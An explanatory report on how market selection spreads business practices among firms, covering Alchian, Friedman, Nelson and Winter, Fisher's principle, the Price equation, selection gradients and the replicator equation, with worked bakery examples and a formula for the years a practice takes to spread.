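# How fast markets select a business practice: replicator dynamics, Fisher's principle and the Price equation

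## The idea that markets select among ways of running a firm

Market selection is the process by which competition changes the mix of firms in an industry. When firms that use one practice grow faster than firms that use another, their share of sales rises and their practice becomes more common, even if no manager changes how a firm is run. Economists borrowed the idea from Darwin, and the branch of economics that uses it is called evolutionary economics.

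A practice is a way of doing business that a firm keeps for some time and that rivals may lack or copy. Suppose a town has twenty bakeries of equal size, and two of them bake only to order. Those two throw away less bread, put the savings into new shops, and after some years sell a third of the town's bread. More of the town's bread is now baked to order, so the average loaf involves less waste even if no bakery has become less wasteful. This is a selection effect, a change that comes from some firms growing faster than others. Over the same years, a few of the other eighteen owners may well have noticed and started baking to order themselves. Such a change inside firms is a learning effect, as are invention and plain decline.

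Either way, bread made to order accounts for a larger share of the town's sales, and you can't tell the two apart from a glance at the sales figures. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how many years a practice with some advantage takes to go from rare to common, and how much of that rise is due to selection.

### What selection needs

Selection can work on an industry only if three conditions hold. Firms must differ in how they work, because otherwise growth cannot favour one practice over another. The differences must last. If two bakeries bake to order this year and a different two do so next year, the first two will have gone back to the old way by the time they can use the extra profit to grow. The differences must also affect growth. A practice that raises profit does not spread by selection if the owner spends the profit and the firm stays the same size.

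Andersen (2004), in *Population Thinking and Evolutionary Economic Analysis*, emphasizes that firms differ and are slow to change. Managers have limited powers of calculation, so they keep doing roughly what they did before, and this keeps firms different from one another. He contrasts this view with the common habit of treating an industry as a class with a few typical features, which is harmless for many purposes but hides selection completely, because selection acts on the variation around the typical firm.

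Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, define selection as a change in how a trait is distributed across a population while the traits of individual members stay fixed, and they insist that calling a change selection is a claim about its causes. In their example, a wolverine that catches the slowest reindeer in a herd raises the herd's average speed, though no reindeer runs any faster than before. An avalanche can also shift the average, even though speed has no effect on which reindeer die, and we can't distinguish the two cases by counting survivors alone. Likewise, the bakeries' growth might owe more to a good location than to baking to order.

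Selection does not have to improve anything. Hodgson and Knudsen point out that a dictator who shut down the most efficient firms would also be selecting. In economics, fitness therefore means only the growth rate of a firm, or of a group of firms with the same practice. It does not mean profit or efficiency, though these may be related to growth.

### Survival without foresight

The modern discussion starts with Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles. *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a study of his early career, traces his interest in uncertainty to his work on military systems analysis at the RAND Corporation, a think tank. Textbooks at the time described a firm as choosing whatever action gives the most profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that this rule can't guide a firm when nobody can foresee the results.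 Each action has a range of possible outcomes, and these ranges overlap. One action may have both a higher average profit and a greater chance of a heavy loss than another, so it is meaningless to ask which of the two is the "maximum".

He avoided the problem by setting motives aside. Firms that realize profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning, if any, led to those results. Survival depends on how a firm performs relative to its actual competitors, so the best firm succeeds even if all of them perform poorly.

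In Alchian's best-known illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago, each on a road picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might credit their drivers with foresight. If the petrol supplies then move to another road, cars start moving there instead, although no driver has changed roads. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict the traffic without knowing anything about the drivers.

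A less famous example in the same article is closer to business. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman truthfully says he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used little labour for each unit of capital now have lower costs than the rest, and a better chance of surviving. As the others drop out, the industry's average ratio of labour to capital falls, as the textbook would predict, through selection and without any firm learning.

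Alchian was equally interested in the effects of luck. He took from the mathematician Émile Borel a game in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day, each pair playing until the winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would remain after a thousand years. A firm may therefore have lasted a century by luck alone, and to judge how likely that is, one would have to know how many firms started. The same problem arises when a practice is judged by the firms that survived with it.

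Alchian then added purposeful behaviour to his account. Firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and he explained conventional markups and "proper" advertising budgets as copied practices that had hardened into rules. Some firms copy imperfectly and happen on something better, which others then copy. He treated imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. So the difficulty of telling selection from copying was there from the start. He said very little about timing, only that if new conditions last "very long" (his quotation marks), different firms will come to dominate.

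### Selection as a defence of profit maximisation

Three years later, Milton Friedman used a similar idea to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. Evidence was growing that businessmen did not make the calculations economic theory attributed to them, but Friedman argued in his 1953 essay on method that this hardly mattered. Even if a firm's behaviour came from "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot", the firm would prosper and gain the means to expand when it happened to act as a well-informed profit maximiser would. Otherwise it would lose resources and could last only with money from outside. He concluded that economists could assume profit maximisation as a fair summary of what a firm must do to survive.

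Both evolutionary economists and defenders of the textbook theory trace their ideas to Alchian, but he made a more modest claim than Friedman. Alchian held that firms that do better than their actual rivals survive, and he doubted that this would bring an industry to the best possible behaviour. Friedman's argument requires behaviour close to the best.

The most probing early reply to Friedman was Sidney Winter's Yale dissertation, *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), which he began in 1959. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalls building simple models of an industry under selection and finding that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. In *Optimisation and Evolution*, Hodgson (1994) describes Winter's critique as an attempt to identify the circumstances in which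 selection could favour maximisers at all, and notes that it is much less well known than the essay it answered.

Persistence, the easier of the two main conditions to see, means that successful behaviour stays with the firm that succeeded. Friedman's own wording shows why the argument needs it, because he allows a firm's behaviour to be set by random chance. A firm that hits on the right price by chance makes money this year. Next year it has more money, but its price is again set by chance. Selection has enlarged a firm whose good behaviour has not lasted, which does not improve the industry's average.

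The other condition is that profit must lead to growth. In Winter's version, firms expand by reinvesting the profits they keep, so their growth also depends on how much their owners save. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) models firms that can buy inputs only with their own retained earnings. Which firms survive depends on both their returns and their owners' patience, so a mediocre firm whose owner saves a lot can outlast a better one whose owner saves less. When owners are equally patient, a profit maximiser with a consistently higher return does drive out the others, and to that extent Friedman was right.

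Blume and Easley's other findings weaken his argument. As firms grow, changes in output move prices, which can change the ranking of firms by profit. If prices respond strongly enough, the industry may cycle forever without settling into the textbook efficient state. Outside finance does not solve this problem, because when investors disagree about which firms will do well, the mistaken ones may grow richer and keep badly run firms going indefinitely.

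This weakens Friedman's use of selection much more than it weakens selection itself. He used it to justify assuming that firms maximise profit, which requires the process to continue until it reaches the optimum. Estimating how a practice spreads requires only that firms with the practice grow faster than firms without it, by a margin that lasts long enough to matter.

### Routines

Winter still had to explain why firms' behaviour would persist. He found the answer in the work of Richard Cyert, James March and Herbert Simon at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, who studied business decisions by direct observation. They found that large firms set prices, output and inputs mostly by standard operating procedures, with some local bargaining, rather than by weighing the alternatives case by case. The Carnegie group described the firm well but said little about whole industries. Winter had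 models of industries but had chosen their rules of behaviour mainly for mathematical convenience, so the two bodies of work complemented each other.

Winter developed the combination with Richard Nelson, in conversations that began in earnest at RAND in the later 1960s. In 1969 they set out to turn a working paper into an article. The article failed, but the effort led to a book, Nelson and Winter (1982), *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. In the book, firms have capabilities and decision rules and search for better ones, and the less profitable firms tend to lose out to the most profitable. Nelson and Winter explored the consequences by computer simulation. Organisational routines act somewhat like genes because they differ from firm to firm and change slowly, and firms with good routines earn the money to expand. Nelson and Winter also saw a weakness in the argument for selection,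 which is that selection changes market conditions, and the most profitable rule under one set of conditions may not be the most profitable under another. Blume and Easley later confirmed this in their model.

### Speed, and three tools from biology

Selection can be slow even when its direction is steady. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a 2017 special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, points out that founding, failure and change in organisations all take time, so an industry on any given date may look nothing like the state it is heading towards. It cites simulations by Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison in which competition took very long to approach that state, and weaker strategies with an early foothold often persisted. How strongly real markets reward better firms has to be settled by evidence, but estimating how many years selection takes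 also requires some mathematics, most of which economists found in population biology.

The oldest of these ideas comes from R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics and population genetics. His 1930 book on natural selection contains a "fundamental theorem" that the rate of increase in a species' fitness equals the genetic variance (a measure of spread) in fitness among its members. Fisher compared the theorem to the second law of thermodynamics. His readers found the proof almost unintelligible, and most thought the theorem held only in special cases, because average fitness does not rise forever.

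Some forty years later, George Price showed in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear* (1972) that Fisher had meant only the part of the change in average fitness that natural selection produces. The rest comes from changes in the environment, in which Fisher included the other members of the species and their genes, and it can cancel the gain entirely. Read this way, the theorem is correct. Economists use a looser form of it, Fisher's principle, in which selection changes a population's average at a speed set by how much its members differ.

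Price had by then found a more general result. In papers of 1970 and 1972, he split the change in any average into a part due to some members growing faster than others and a part due to the members themselves changing. This Price equation makes the distinction between a selection effect and a learning effect exact. Andersen, who did much to recommend the equation to economists, calls the second part an innovation effect and warns that the equation suits fairly short periods, because selection pressures change over long ones.

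The replicator equation came from evolutionary game theory, which Price and the biologist John Maynard Smith helped to found in 1973. Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker wrote down the equation in 1978. In it, a strategy's share of a population grows in proportion to its fitness minus the population's average fitness. With market shares in place of population shares, the equation describes an industry, and solving it gives the time a practice takes to get from one share to another.

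Metcalfe (1994), in *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process*, combined the replicator rule and Fisher's principle for a population of competing firms. He also let firms gain from size, so that growth could increase the advantage that had caused it, and examined how different kinds of increasing returns alter selection.

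## Choosing the population, the practice and the measure of fitness

To estimate how fast a practice spreads, a forecaster compares the growth of firms that use it with the growth of firms that don't. The forecaster first has to decide which firms to include, when a firm counts as a user, how to measure its size, and which other differences between firms to adjust for. A bad choice on any of these can make the practice look advantageous when it isn't, or hide a real advantage.

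### Which firms compete

The population should consist of firms that compete for the same customers. Suppose a researcher pools bakeries from two towns that are too far apart for anyone to shop in both. Each town buys £1 million of bread a year, and bakeries that bake to order have 80% of sales in the first town and 20% in the second. Every bakery in the first town raises its sales by 5% a year, while sales in the second are flat. The practice makes no difference to growth in either town. In the pooled figures, though, bakeries that bake to order grow by 4% a year and the others by 1%. The researcher can catch this error by splitting the data by town, because the gap disappears within each one.

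Industry codes, which statistical agencies use to sort firms by what they produce, are a poor way to identify a population of competing firms. A supermarket that bakes its own bread counts as a retailer, although it may be the bakeries' main rival. *Entrepreneurs and Economic Selection* (2009), a study of labour productivity in Denmark, lists the lack of a clear definition of competing populations as the most notable hurdle for research of this kind. Holm (2014), in *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth*, gives some of the reasons. Firms sell in several markets at once and compete with imports at home and foreign firms abroad, and these problems are worse in a small open economy.

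Holm also measured the effect of ignoring industry boundaries. From 1992 to 2010, Danish resources shifted from manufacturing, where output per worker is high because each worker uses a lot of capital, towards services, where it is low. Treating the whole economy as one population makes this shift look like selection for unproductive firms, which partly offsets the selection for productive firms within each industry. Efficiency is also a poor guide to which industries will grow. Danish consumer prices for computers fell by 80% between 2000 and 2013, and an industry whose prices fall that far can become much more efficient without attracting a larger share of the economy's resources.

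Sales data alone may not be enough to identify the right population. One firm's gain in share should be its rivals' loss, but according to Holm, the economist John Sutton found that changes in firms' market shares were independent of each other in most industries. Alex Coad and Mercedes Teruel found the expected negative relationship, but only with a technique that allowed for the influence of rivals' growth on one another. It may be more useful to ask where a firm's customers would go if it closed.

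### When a firm counts as a user

A forecaster should classify firms by what they did at the start of the period and then measure how much they grew. Classifying them at the end can reverse cause and effect. A bakery that grew quickly for other reasons, and could then afford to reorganise around orders, would be classified as a user, and its earlier growth would be wrongly credited to the practice. Adoption during the period is a learning effect and should be measured separately.

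The calculation must include firms that close. Suppose ten bakeries with equal sales bake to order, two fail, and the other eight each increase their sales by 10%. The survivors' growth suggests a successful practice, but the group's sales have fallen by 12%. The group's growth rate should come from its total sales, since a simple average of the firms' rates would give a market stall as much weight as a chain.

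It also helps to check the list of users a year later. If most of them have dropped the practice, any difference in growth probably has another cause.

### Sales or jobs

Market share in this report means a share of sales, but many studies of selection measure firms by employment instead. The choice matters most for practices that save labour. Suppose order bakers start with 10% of a town's bread sales and 10 of its 100 bakery workers. Some years later they have 15% of an unchanged sales total and employ 9 people, while the other bakeries employ 85. Their share of sales has risen by half, but their share of jobs has slipped from 10% to 9.6%. Whether to use sales or employment depends on whether the question is how much bread comes from order bakers or how many people work for them.

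The two measures also give different results in empirical studies. Holm reviews studies that split the growth of labour productivity (output per worker) into selection and learning, and finds that selection generally looks stronger when researchers weight firms by employment than by sales. In the most striking case, Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that selection accounted for 85% of the growth of labour productivity in US manufacturing from 1977 to 1982 when they weighted plants by hours worked. They generally found little selection when they weighted plants by output. Holm concludes that the method suits the movement of workers between firms but can't capture firms taking market share from each other.

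Part of this disagreement may be an artifact of the calculation. If the weights are employment, a firm temporarily short of staff in the first year has high output per worker, and when it fills its vacancies it looks like a productive firm that grew. If the weights are sales, a firm with an unusually good first year also has high output per worker, but it seems to shrink when its sales return to normal. A forecaster who sorts firms by a practice avoids most of this problem, because a year of unusual sales or staffing does not usually change whether a bakery bakes to order.

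### Growth rather than efficiency

An efficient firm does not necessarily grow fast, and data on firms make efficiency and growth especially easy to confuse. Most records show a producer's revenue but not how many units it sold. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, studied industries with separate data on quantities and prices. This let them distinguish physical productivity, the quantity a producer makes from its inputs, from revenue productivity, the money it earns from them.

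Suppose one bakery makes 20 loaves per hour of work and sells them at £2, while a second makes 15 and sells them at £3 because it is next to a railway station. The first earns £40 an hour and the second £45, so the less efficient bakery looks more productive when output is measured by revenue. Foster and colleagues found that producers with higher physical productivity tend to charge lower prices, while those with higher revenue productivity tend to charge higher ones. An efficient producer that passes its savings on to customers can therefore look only averagely productive in revenue data.

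Earlier research linked survival to revenue productivity. Foster and colleagues argue that this research mixed together the effects of technical efficiency and demand, which work against each other in the revenue figure, and so understated how much each matters for survival. They also found that young producers charge lower prices, so revenue data understate their efficiency.

Both bakeries might prosper, one through low costs and one through its position, because markets select on something closer to profitability than to efficiency. A practice can therefore spread without making any firm more efficient, for example by letting firms charge more, and a practice that saves inputs can fail to spread if customers dislike the result. Profit need not lead to growth either, so a forecaster should measure a practice's fitness directly, by the growth of the firms that use it.

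### Other traits of the users

Users of a practice are seldom a random sample of firms. They may be younger, larger or better managed than the rest, and some of their extra growth may have nothing to do with the practice. Biologists face the same problem because animals' traits are often correlated. *Selection on Multiple Traits*, a note accompanying CSHL Press's textbook on evolution, describes a 1977 drought that killed most of the finches on one Galápagos island. As small seeds ran out, birds had to crack larger ones. The survivors were heavier on average and had deeper and longer beaks. When researchers considered the traits together, they found that selection had mainly favoured weight and beak depth. They found no evidence of selection on beak length, which may have increased only because it was correlated with the other traits.

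In *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, the biologists Lande and Arnold (1983) proposed regressing relative fitness on all the relevant traits at once. Each trait's partial coefficient, called its selection gradient, measures how much fitness changes with that trait while the other traits in the regression stay the same. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2016) adapted the method to firms in *Confounded, augmented and constrained replicator dynamics*.

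Their procedure needs two censuses of the same population. A firm's relative fitness, w, is its share in the later census divided by its share in the earlier one. The researcher regresses w on the traits that firms had in the earlier census, with an intercept, and weights each firm by its earlier share. With a practice and one other trait, the equation is

w = b₀ + b₁ × (uses the practice) + b₂ × (has the other trait) + error,

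and b₁ is the selection gradient of the practice.

Suppose there are 100 bakeries with equal sales, and young bakeries grow faster than old ones whatever their methods.

| Bakeries | Number | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Young, bake to order | 15 | 10% |
| Old, bake to order | 5 | 2% |
| Young, bake in advance | 20 | 8% |
| Old, bake in advance | 60 | 0% |

Bakeries that bake to order grow by 8% on average and the others by 2%, a difference of 6 points. Within each age group, young and old, the difference is only 2 points. The other 4 points arise because young bakeries grow faster and make up three quarters of those that bake to order, against one quarter of the rest.

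The regression gives the same answer on a slightly different scale. Average growth is 3.2%, so b₁ is 0.02/1.032, or about 0.019, and b₂ is 0.08/1.032, or about 0.078. If no bakery changes its methods, selection changes the practice share by

b₁ × (variance of the practice) + b₂ × (covariance of the practice with youth).

The variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The covariance is the fraction of bakeries with both traits minus the product of the two separate fractions, or 0.15 − 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.08. The two terms come to 0.31 and 0.62 percentage points, so the practice's share rises from 20% to 20.93%, and only a third of the rise is due to the practice itself.

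Both the 6-point and the 2-point differences are correct. This year the practice is gaining share at the speed that a 6-point difference implies. That will continue only as long as its users remain unusually young, but these bakeries will age. An old bakery could expect to gain 2 points by switching, and that figure is the safer basis for a forecast over many years.

### When traits help or hinder each other

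The same sum can give a very different result if the traits are related in other ways. Holm and colleagues classify these relationships by whether two traits tend to occur together and whether growth favours both.

| Correlation between the traits | Gradients | Class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | Univariate selection | Each trait changes according to its own gradient |
| Positive | Same sign | Positive augmentation | Each speeds up the other's change |
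| Negative | Opposite signs | Negative augmentation | Each speeds up the other's change |
| Positive | Opposite signs | Gradient constraint | Each holds back the other |
| Negative | Same sign | Correlation constraint | Each holds back the other |

Order baking and youth are an example of positive augmentation. As an example of a constraint, Holm and colleagues suggest an industry in which firms grow faster if they have low wage costs and if they can easily adapt their workforce. Frequent staff changes mean retraining and lost know-how, so the adaptable firms have higher costs. Both traits affect growth, but the industry's average for each might not change.

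In the extreme case, which they call confounded selection, the average moves in the opposite direction to the gradient. They show this with simulated populations of 100 equal firms, each with three traits drawn at random. Growth follows a fixed rule that penalises the first trait and rewards the other two. When the traits were uncorrelated, the first trait had a gradient of −0.41 in a typical run, and its average fell by 0.38. They then raised the correlation between the first two traits in steps, with 100 runs at each step. In one run at a correlation of 0.95, the first trait had a gradient of −0.51, but its average rose by 0.08.

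In that run, selection against the first trait contributed −0.53 to the change in its average, its link with the second trait contributed +0.50, and the third trait contributed the remaining +0.11. The simulation's rules made the first and third traits independent, but they happened to be somewhat correlated in this draw of 100 firms, which made the total change positive. Real industries often have fewer than 100 firms, so chance correlations can also decide whether a practice gains or loses share over a few years.

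The simulations illustrate the arithmetic of selection but don't show how often real industries behave this way. They also leave out entry, exit and change within firms, which a researcher using real data has to include.

### What the regression can miss

The reliability of a selection gradient depends on which traits the regression includes. Mitchell-Olds and Shaw (1987), in *Regression Analysis of Natural Selection*, warned that unmeasured influences on fitness and very closely correlated traits can both make the results seriously misleading. The bakery example shows why close correlation is a problem. Only five old bakeries bake to order, and if none did, we could not compare old bakeries that bake to order with old bakeries that don't.

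Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, a review of forty years of work with the method, treats the unmeasured influences as a causal question that statistics alone can't settle. Male birds with long tails may win more mates because of their tails, or because healthy males both grow long tails and attract mates. Malte Andersson settled this for the long-tailed widowbird by cutting and gluing tail feathers, and found that longer tails did bring more mates. Similarly, well-managed firms may be both more likely to adopt the practice and more likely to succeed. The closest equivalent to Andersson's experiment would be an event that gave the practice to some firms for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

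Noise also inflates estimated gradients. Svensson reports that across thousands of estimates from nature, relative fitness changed by an average of 16% for each standard deviation of a trait. A later analysis of studies repeated over time suggested the true average could be as low as 5% after accounting for sampling error.

Adding more traits doesn't always improve the analysis, because the method assumes that each one affects fitness directly, not through another trait. If baking to order helps a bakery grow by reducing waste, a regression that holds waste constant will show little or no benefit from the practice, even though the practice reduced the waste. A forecaster should therefore hold constant the traits that firms had for other reasons, such as age, and leave out the ones that the practice changes.

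### Labour and capital markets

Firms also compete for workers and for finance, and a practice that customers like may put off employees or lenders. *The reason why profitable firms do not necessarily grow* (Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe, 2014), an early draft of the 2016 paper, describes how competition for workers can affect which firms grow, even when customers care only about price. A firm with low costs undercuts its rivals and needs more staff. If it cannot hire enough workers at the going wage, it has to pay more, and its costs rise as it grows. The firm with the lowest costs may then not grow fastest.

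A practice can meet this kind of resistance directly. Suppose baking to order cuts waste enough to add 7 points to a bakery's yearly growth. Bakers demand higher pay for the unpredictable hours, which takes away 3 points, and banks lend less because the income is irregular, which takes away another point. Bakeries that bake to order then grow 3 points faster than their rivals.

If the researcher holds wages and loan terms constant, the regression will show an advantage of 7 points, which reflects only the practice's success with customers. The forecast needs the 3-point advantage found without those controls, because a bakery that adopts order baking also takes on its higher wages and worse loan terms. But if order bakers pay higher wages only because they tend to be in city centres, where all employers pay more, wages belong in the regression.

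## Writing the replicator equation and solving it for time

A forecaster who knows how fast a practice's users and other firms grow can calculate the practice's future share with arithmetic alone. The calculation starts with the share of a single firm.

### From growth rates to shares

A bakery that sells £100,000 of bread in a town that buys £1 million has a market share of 10%. If its sales grow by 20% in a year and the town's by 10%, it now sells £120,000 out of £1.1 million, and its share is 10.9%. In general, a firm with share m_i and yearly growth rate g_i will have, a year later, the share

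m_i' = m_i × (1 + g_i) / (1 + ḡ),

where ḡ is the growth rate of the whole population's sales. It is also the average of the firms' growth rates, if each firm counts in proportion to its share. A firm with half of all sales that grows by 6%, for example, adds 3% to the total. The fraction (1 + g_i)/(1 + ḡ) is the firm's relative fitness, w.

Subtracting m_i from both sides gives the change in share over the year:

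m_i' − m_i = m_i × (g_i − ḡ) / (1 + ḡ).

A firm gains share only if it grows faster than the average, and for a given growth rate a large firm gains or loses more share than a small one.

The algebra is simpler if time runs continuously. The growth rate of a fraction is the growth rate of its top minus the growth rate of its bottom, and a market share is a firm's sales over total sales. A share therefore grows at the rate g_i − ḡ, and

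dm_i/dt = m_i (g_i − ḡ),

where dm_i/dt is the speed at which the share is changing at that moment. This is the usual form of the replicator equation. The divisor 1 + ḡ has gone because total sales hardly change in an instant.

Karev, Novozhilov and Berezovskaya (2009), in *On the asymptotic behavior of the solutions to the replicator equation*, derive the same equation for any population whose groups each have their own growth rate. They note that populations whose total sizes have changed in very different ways can obey the same replicator equation. For example, a boom that adds 3 points to every bakery's growth has no effect on their shares.

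Heinrich, Yang and Dai (2020), in *Levels of structural change*, a study of Chinese industry, point out that if fitness means realised growth, the replicator equation is an identity. It is true of any set of firms, however they compete, so no data could refute it. A theory becomes testable only when it ties growth to something else, such as productivity or cost. They also warn that a firm's value added (its sales minus the inputs it buys in) can be zero or negative, in which case its growth rate makes little sense. Sales are a less troublesome measure.

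### Where growth differences come from

In Metcalfe's theory, differences in growth come from differences in cost. Cantner, Savin and Vannuccini (2016), in *Replicator dynamics in value chains*, restate it in a few equations. All firms sell the same product at the same price p, and firm i produces a unit at cost c_i. Each firm puts a fixed share of its unit profit into new capacity, so that

g_i = λ (p − c_i),

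with the same λ for every firm.

A bakery sells loaves for £2, makes them for £1.80, and needs £2 of equipment for every loaf a year it can bake. It earns 20p a loaf and reinvests half. That 10p buys a twentieth of the equipment for another loaf a year, so its capacity grows by 5% a year. An otherwise identical rival that makes loaves for £1.70 grows by 7.5% a year. Here λ is 0.25 for each pound of unit profit, which is the fraction of profit reinvested (0.5) divided by the price of the equipment needed for each loaf a year (£2).

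Putting the growth rule into the replicator equation gives

dm_i/dt = λ m_i (c̄ − c_i),

where c̄ is the average cost, again counting each firm in proportion to its share. The price has dropped out. If bread falls to £1.90, the two bakeries grow by 2.5% and 5%, and the gap between them is still 2.5 points. In this theory the price affects how fast the industry grows, and costs alone settle which firms gain share.

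The growth response, a, is the extra yearly growth, in percentage points, that goes with one extra point of profit margin. In the example, the cheaper bakery's margin is 15% of the price and the other's is 10%. Those 5 extra points of margin bring 2.5 extra points of growth, so a is 0.5. In general, a equals the fraction of profit that firms reinvest divided by the capital they need for each pound of yearly sales. For a real industry, it has to be measured.

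In other models, market shares change as customers switch between firms. Silverberg, Dosi and Orsenigo (1988), in *Innovation, Diversity and Diffusion*, simulated an industry that never settles into equilibrium, in which a firm's share rises when the firm is more competitive than the industry average. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, explain the reasoning behind such models, which is that productive firms charge less and firms that charge less gain share. Porcile Meirelles (2012), in *Apresentação*, an introduction to a Brazilian reprint of the 1988 article, explains that the parameter for how strongly shares respond represents how freely firms may compete. Rules or customs that restrain price wars make it smaller, and more competitive firms then gain share more slowly.

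Both accounts lead to a replicator equation, but they make opposite assumptions about prices. Suppose a bakery cuts its costs by 10p a loaf. If it keeps its price at £2, it earns more and can buy ovens, but customers have no new reason to come. If it cuts its price by 10p, customers come, but it earns no more per loaf than before and may have to borrow to serve them. Most firms presumably do some of each. You can't tell from market shares which account is right, but the difference matters if, say, banks stop lending, because that would do much more to hold back the bakery that cut its price than the one that kept its price at £2.

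### Three firms

Take an industry of three firms, A, B and C, with market shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their yearly profits are 5%, 10% and 20% of their capital. They reinvest all their profits, and their sales rise in proportion to their capital, so their sales also grow by 5%, 10% and 20% a year.

| Firm | Share now | Growth rate | Share × (1 + growth) | Share next year | Share after 10 years | Share after 20 years |
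|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 5% | 0.525 | 0.479 | 0.288 | 0.120 |
| B | 0.300 | 10% | 0.330 | 0.301 | 0.275 | 0.183 |
| C | 0.200 | 20% | 0.240 | 0.219 | 0.437 | 0.696 |

The fourth column adds up to 1.095, so the industry grows by 9.5% in the first year. Dividing each entry by 1.095 gives next year's shares. The continuous equation gives a slightly different answer. It implies that C gains 0.2 × (0.20 − 0.095), or 2.1 points a year, compared with the 1.9 points C gains in the first year.

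Firm B grows by 10% every year, which is just above the average in the first year. But C's growing share raises the average to 9.8% in the second year and 10.1% in the third. B's share peaks at 30.2% after two years and then falls every year, even though B still grows at the same rate.

### When profit does not turn into growth

The example assumes that every pound of profit becomes new capacity. If C's owner takes half the profit as dividends, C grows by only 10%, no faster than B, and its share next year is 20.5% instead of 21.9%.

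Blume and Easley find that a firm whose owner saves more can outlast one with a higher return. In their numerical examples, owners put a constant fraction of their firm's revenue back into it, and the fraction is larger for more patient owners. A firm's growth depends on its return multiplied by that fraction. A firm that turns £1 into £1.20, and whose owner puts back 88% of revenue, has £1.06 to work with next year. One that turns £1 into £1.10, and whose owner puts back 97%, has £1.07 and will overtake it. Among profit maximisers with similar long-run returns, survival depends only on the owner's patience.

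Metcalfe, Ramlogan and Uyarra (2002) note in *Economic Development and the Competitive Process* that small firms often choose to stay small even when their products are very profitable. They treat the ability to turn profit into capacity as a competitive strength separate from efficiency, so a less efficient firm that is good at expanding can gain share from a more efficient one that isn't. Other firms can grow only by becoming less efficient.

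Loans and outside investors further loosen the link between profit and growth, since a firm with a 5% profit rate can grow by 20% if somebody lends it the money. At one extreme, Blume and Easley show that investors who all forecast correctly fund only the best firms from the start, so bad firms never operate and no selection takes place. The replicator equation, with its gradual shifts, describes a world in which finance works less well than that.

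Mistaken investors can be hard to drive out. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, an investor always puts an eighth of his savings into a firm that produces a fifth less than a rival from the same inputs. The other investor expects the prices that would prevail if everybody were well informed. The mistaken investor's wealth dwindles to nothing only if the other starts with more than 99.94% of the total wealth. Blume and Easley chose the second investor's rule to illustrate this possibility, and other rules can give the opposite result. The example therefore doesn't show how often mistaken investors survive.

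Price changes caused by growth can even ruin an efficient newcomer. Blume and Easley simulated an industry with two inefficient firms and two products, which customers want in nearly fixed proportions, so a small surplus of either product makes its price collapse. An entrant with a technology that an efficient industry would use loses all its capital, even if it starts with a third of the industry's total. By contrast, two firms that are each the only maker of a different good can't drive each other out, however unequal they are, because a good's price rises without limit as its only maker shrinks.

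Buildings, land or permits may cap the size of an industry. Heinrich and colleagues give a version of the replicator equation that multiplies every firm's growth advantage by the fraction of the industry's capacity that is still unused. In an industry that stays at 90% of capacity, a 10-percentage-point difference in growth rates shrinks to 1 point, and selection takes ten times as long. They didn't use this version for their own estimates, partly because the capacity limit is hard to measure.

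Finally, a firm's growth may depend more on its customers than on itself. Cantner and colleagues model supply chains in which each supplier is tied to one buyer, as when switching would cost too much. For example, one flour mill might charge its bakery 44p for the flour in a loaf, while another charges its bakery 38.5p. If the first bakery's other costs are 90p a loaf and the second's are £1.10, a loaf costs £1.34 in the first chain and £1.485 in the second. The first bakery wins customers and orders more flour, so the more expensive mill gains share of the flour market.

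These complications all affect the growth rates, but not how shares are calculated from them. Direct measurements of the growth of users already include the effects of dividends, loans and falling prices over the period measured, but a forecaster who infers growth from profit has to account for each of them.

### Two practices and the time formula

To forecast the spread of a practice, we can sort firms into two groups. Users have a combined practice share x and grow at rate g₁, and the other firms grow at rate g₀. The difference s = g₁ − g₀ is the selection coefficient.

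The average growth rate is x g₁ + (1 − x) g₀, so the users grow faster than the average by (1 − x) s. Putting this into the replicator equation gives

dx/dt = s x (1 − x).

The easiest way to solve it is to follow the odds of the practice, x/(1 − x), which are simply the users' sales divided by the others' sales. The top of that fraction grows at g₁ and the bottom at g₀, so the odds grow at the constant rate s and after t years have multiplied by e^(st). If the share starts at x₀ and the forecaster wants to know when it reaches x₁, the odds have to rise from x₀/(1 − x₀) to x₁/(1 − x₁). Taking logarithms and dividing by s gives

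years = (1/s) × ln [ x₁ (1 − x₀) / ( x₀ (1 − x₁) ) ].

For a practice's share to go from 1% to 50%, its odds have to rise from 1/99 to 1. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so this takes about 4.6/s years.

| s | 1% to 10% | 10% to 50% | 1% to 50% | 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 120 years | 110 years | 230 years | 110 years |
| 0.05 | 48 years | 44 years | 92 years | 44 years |
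| 0.10 | 24 years | 22 years | 46 years | 22 years |
| 0.20 | 12 years | 11 years | 23 years | 11 years |
| 0.50 | 5 years | 4 years | 9 years | 4 years |

A 5-point advantage in yearly growth is large in most industries, but with selection alone the practice would take 92 years to reach half the market, which is longer than most firms last. With a 50-point advantage, it would take nine years.

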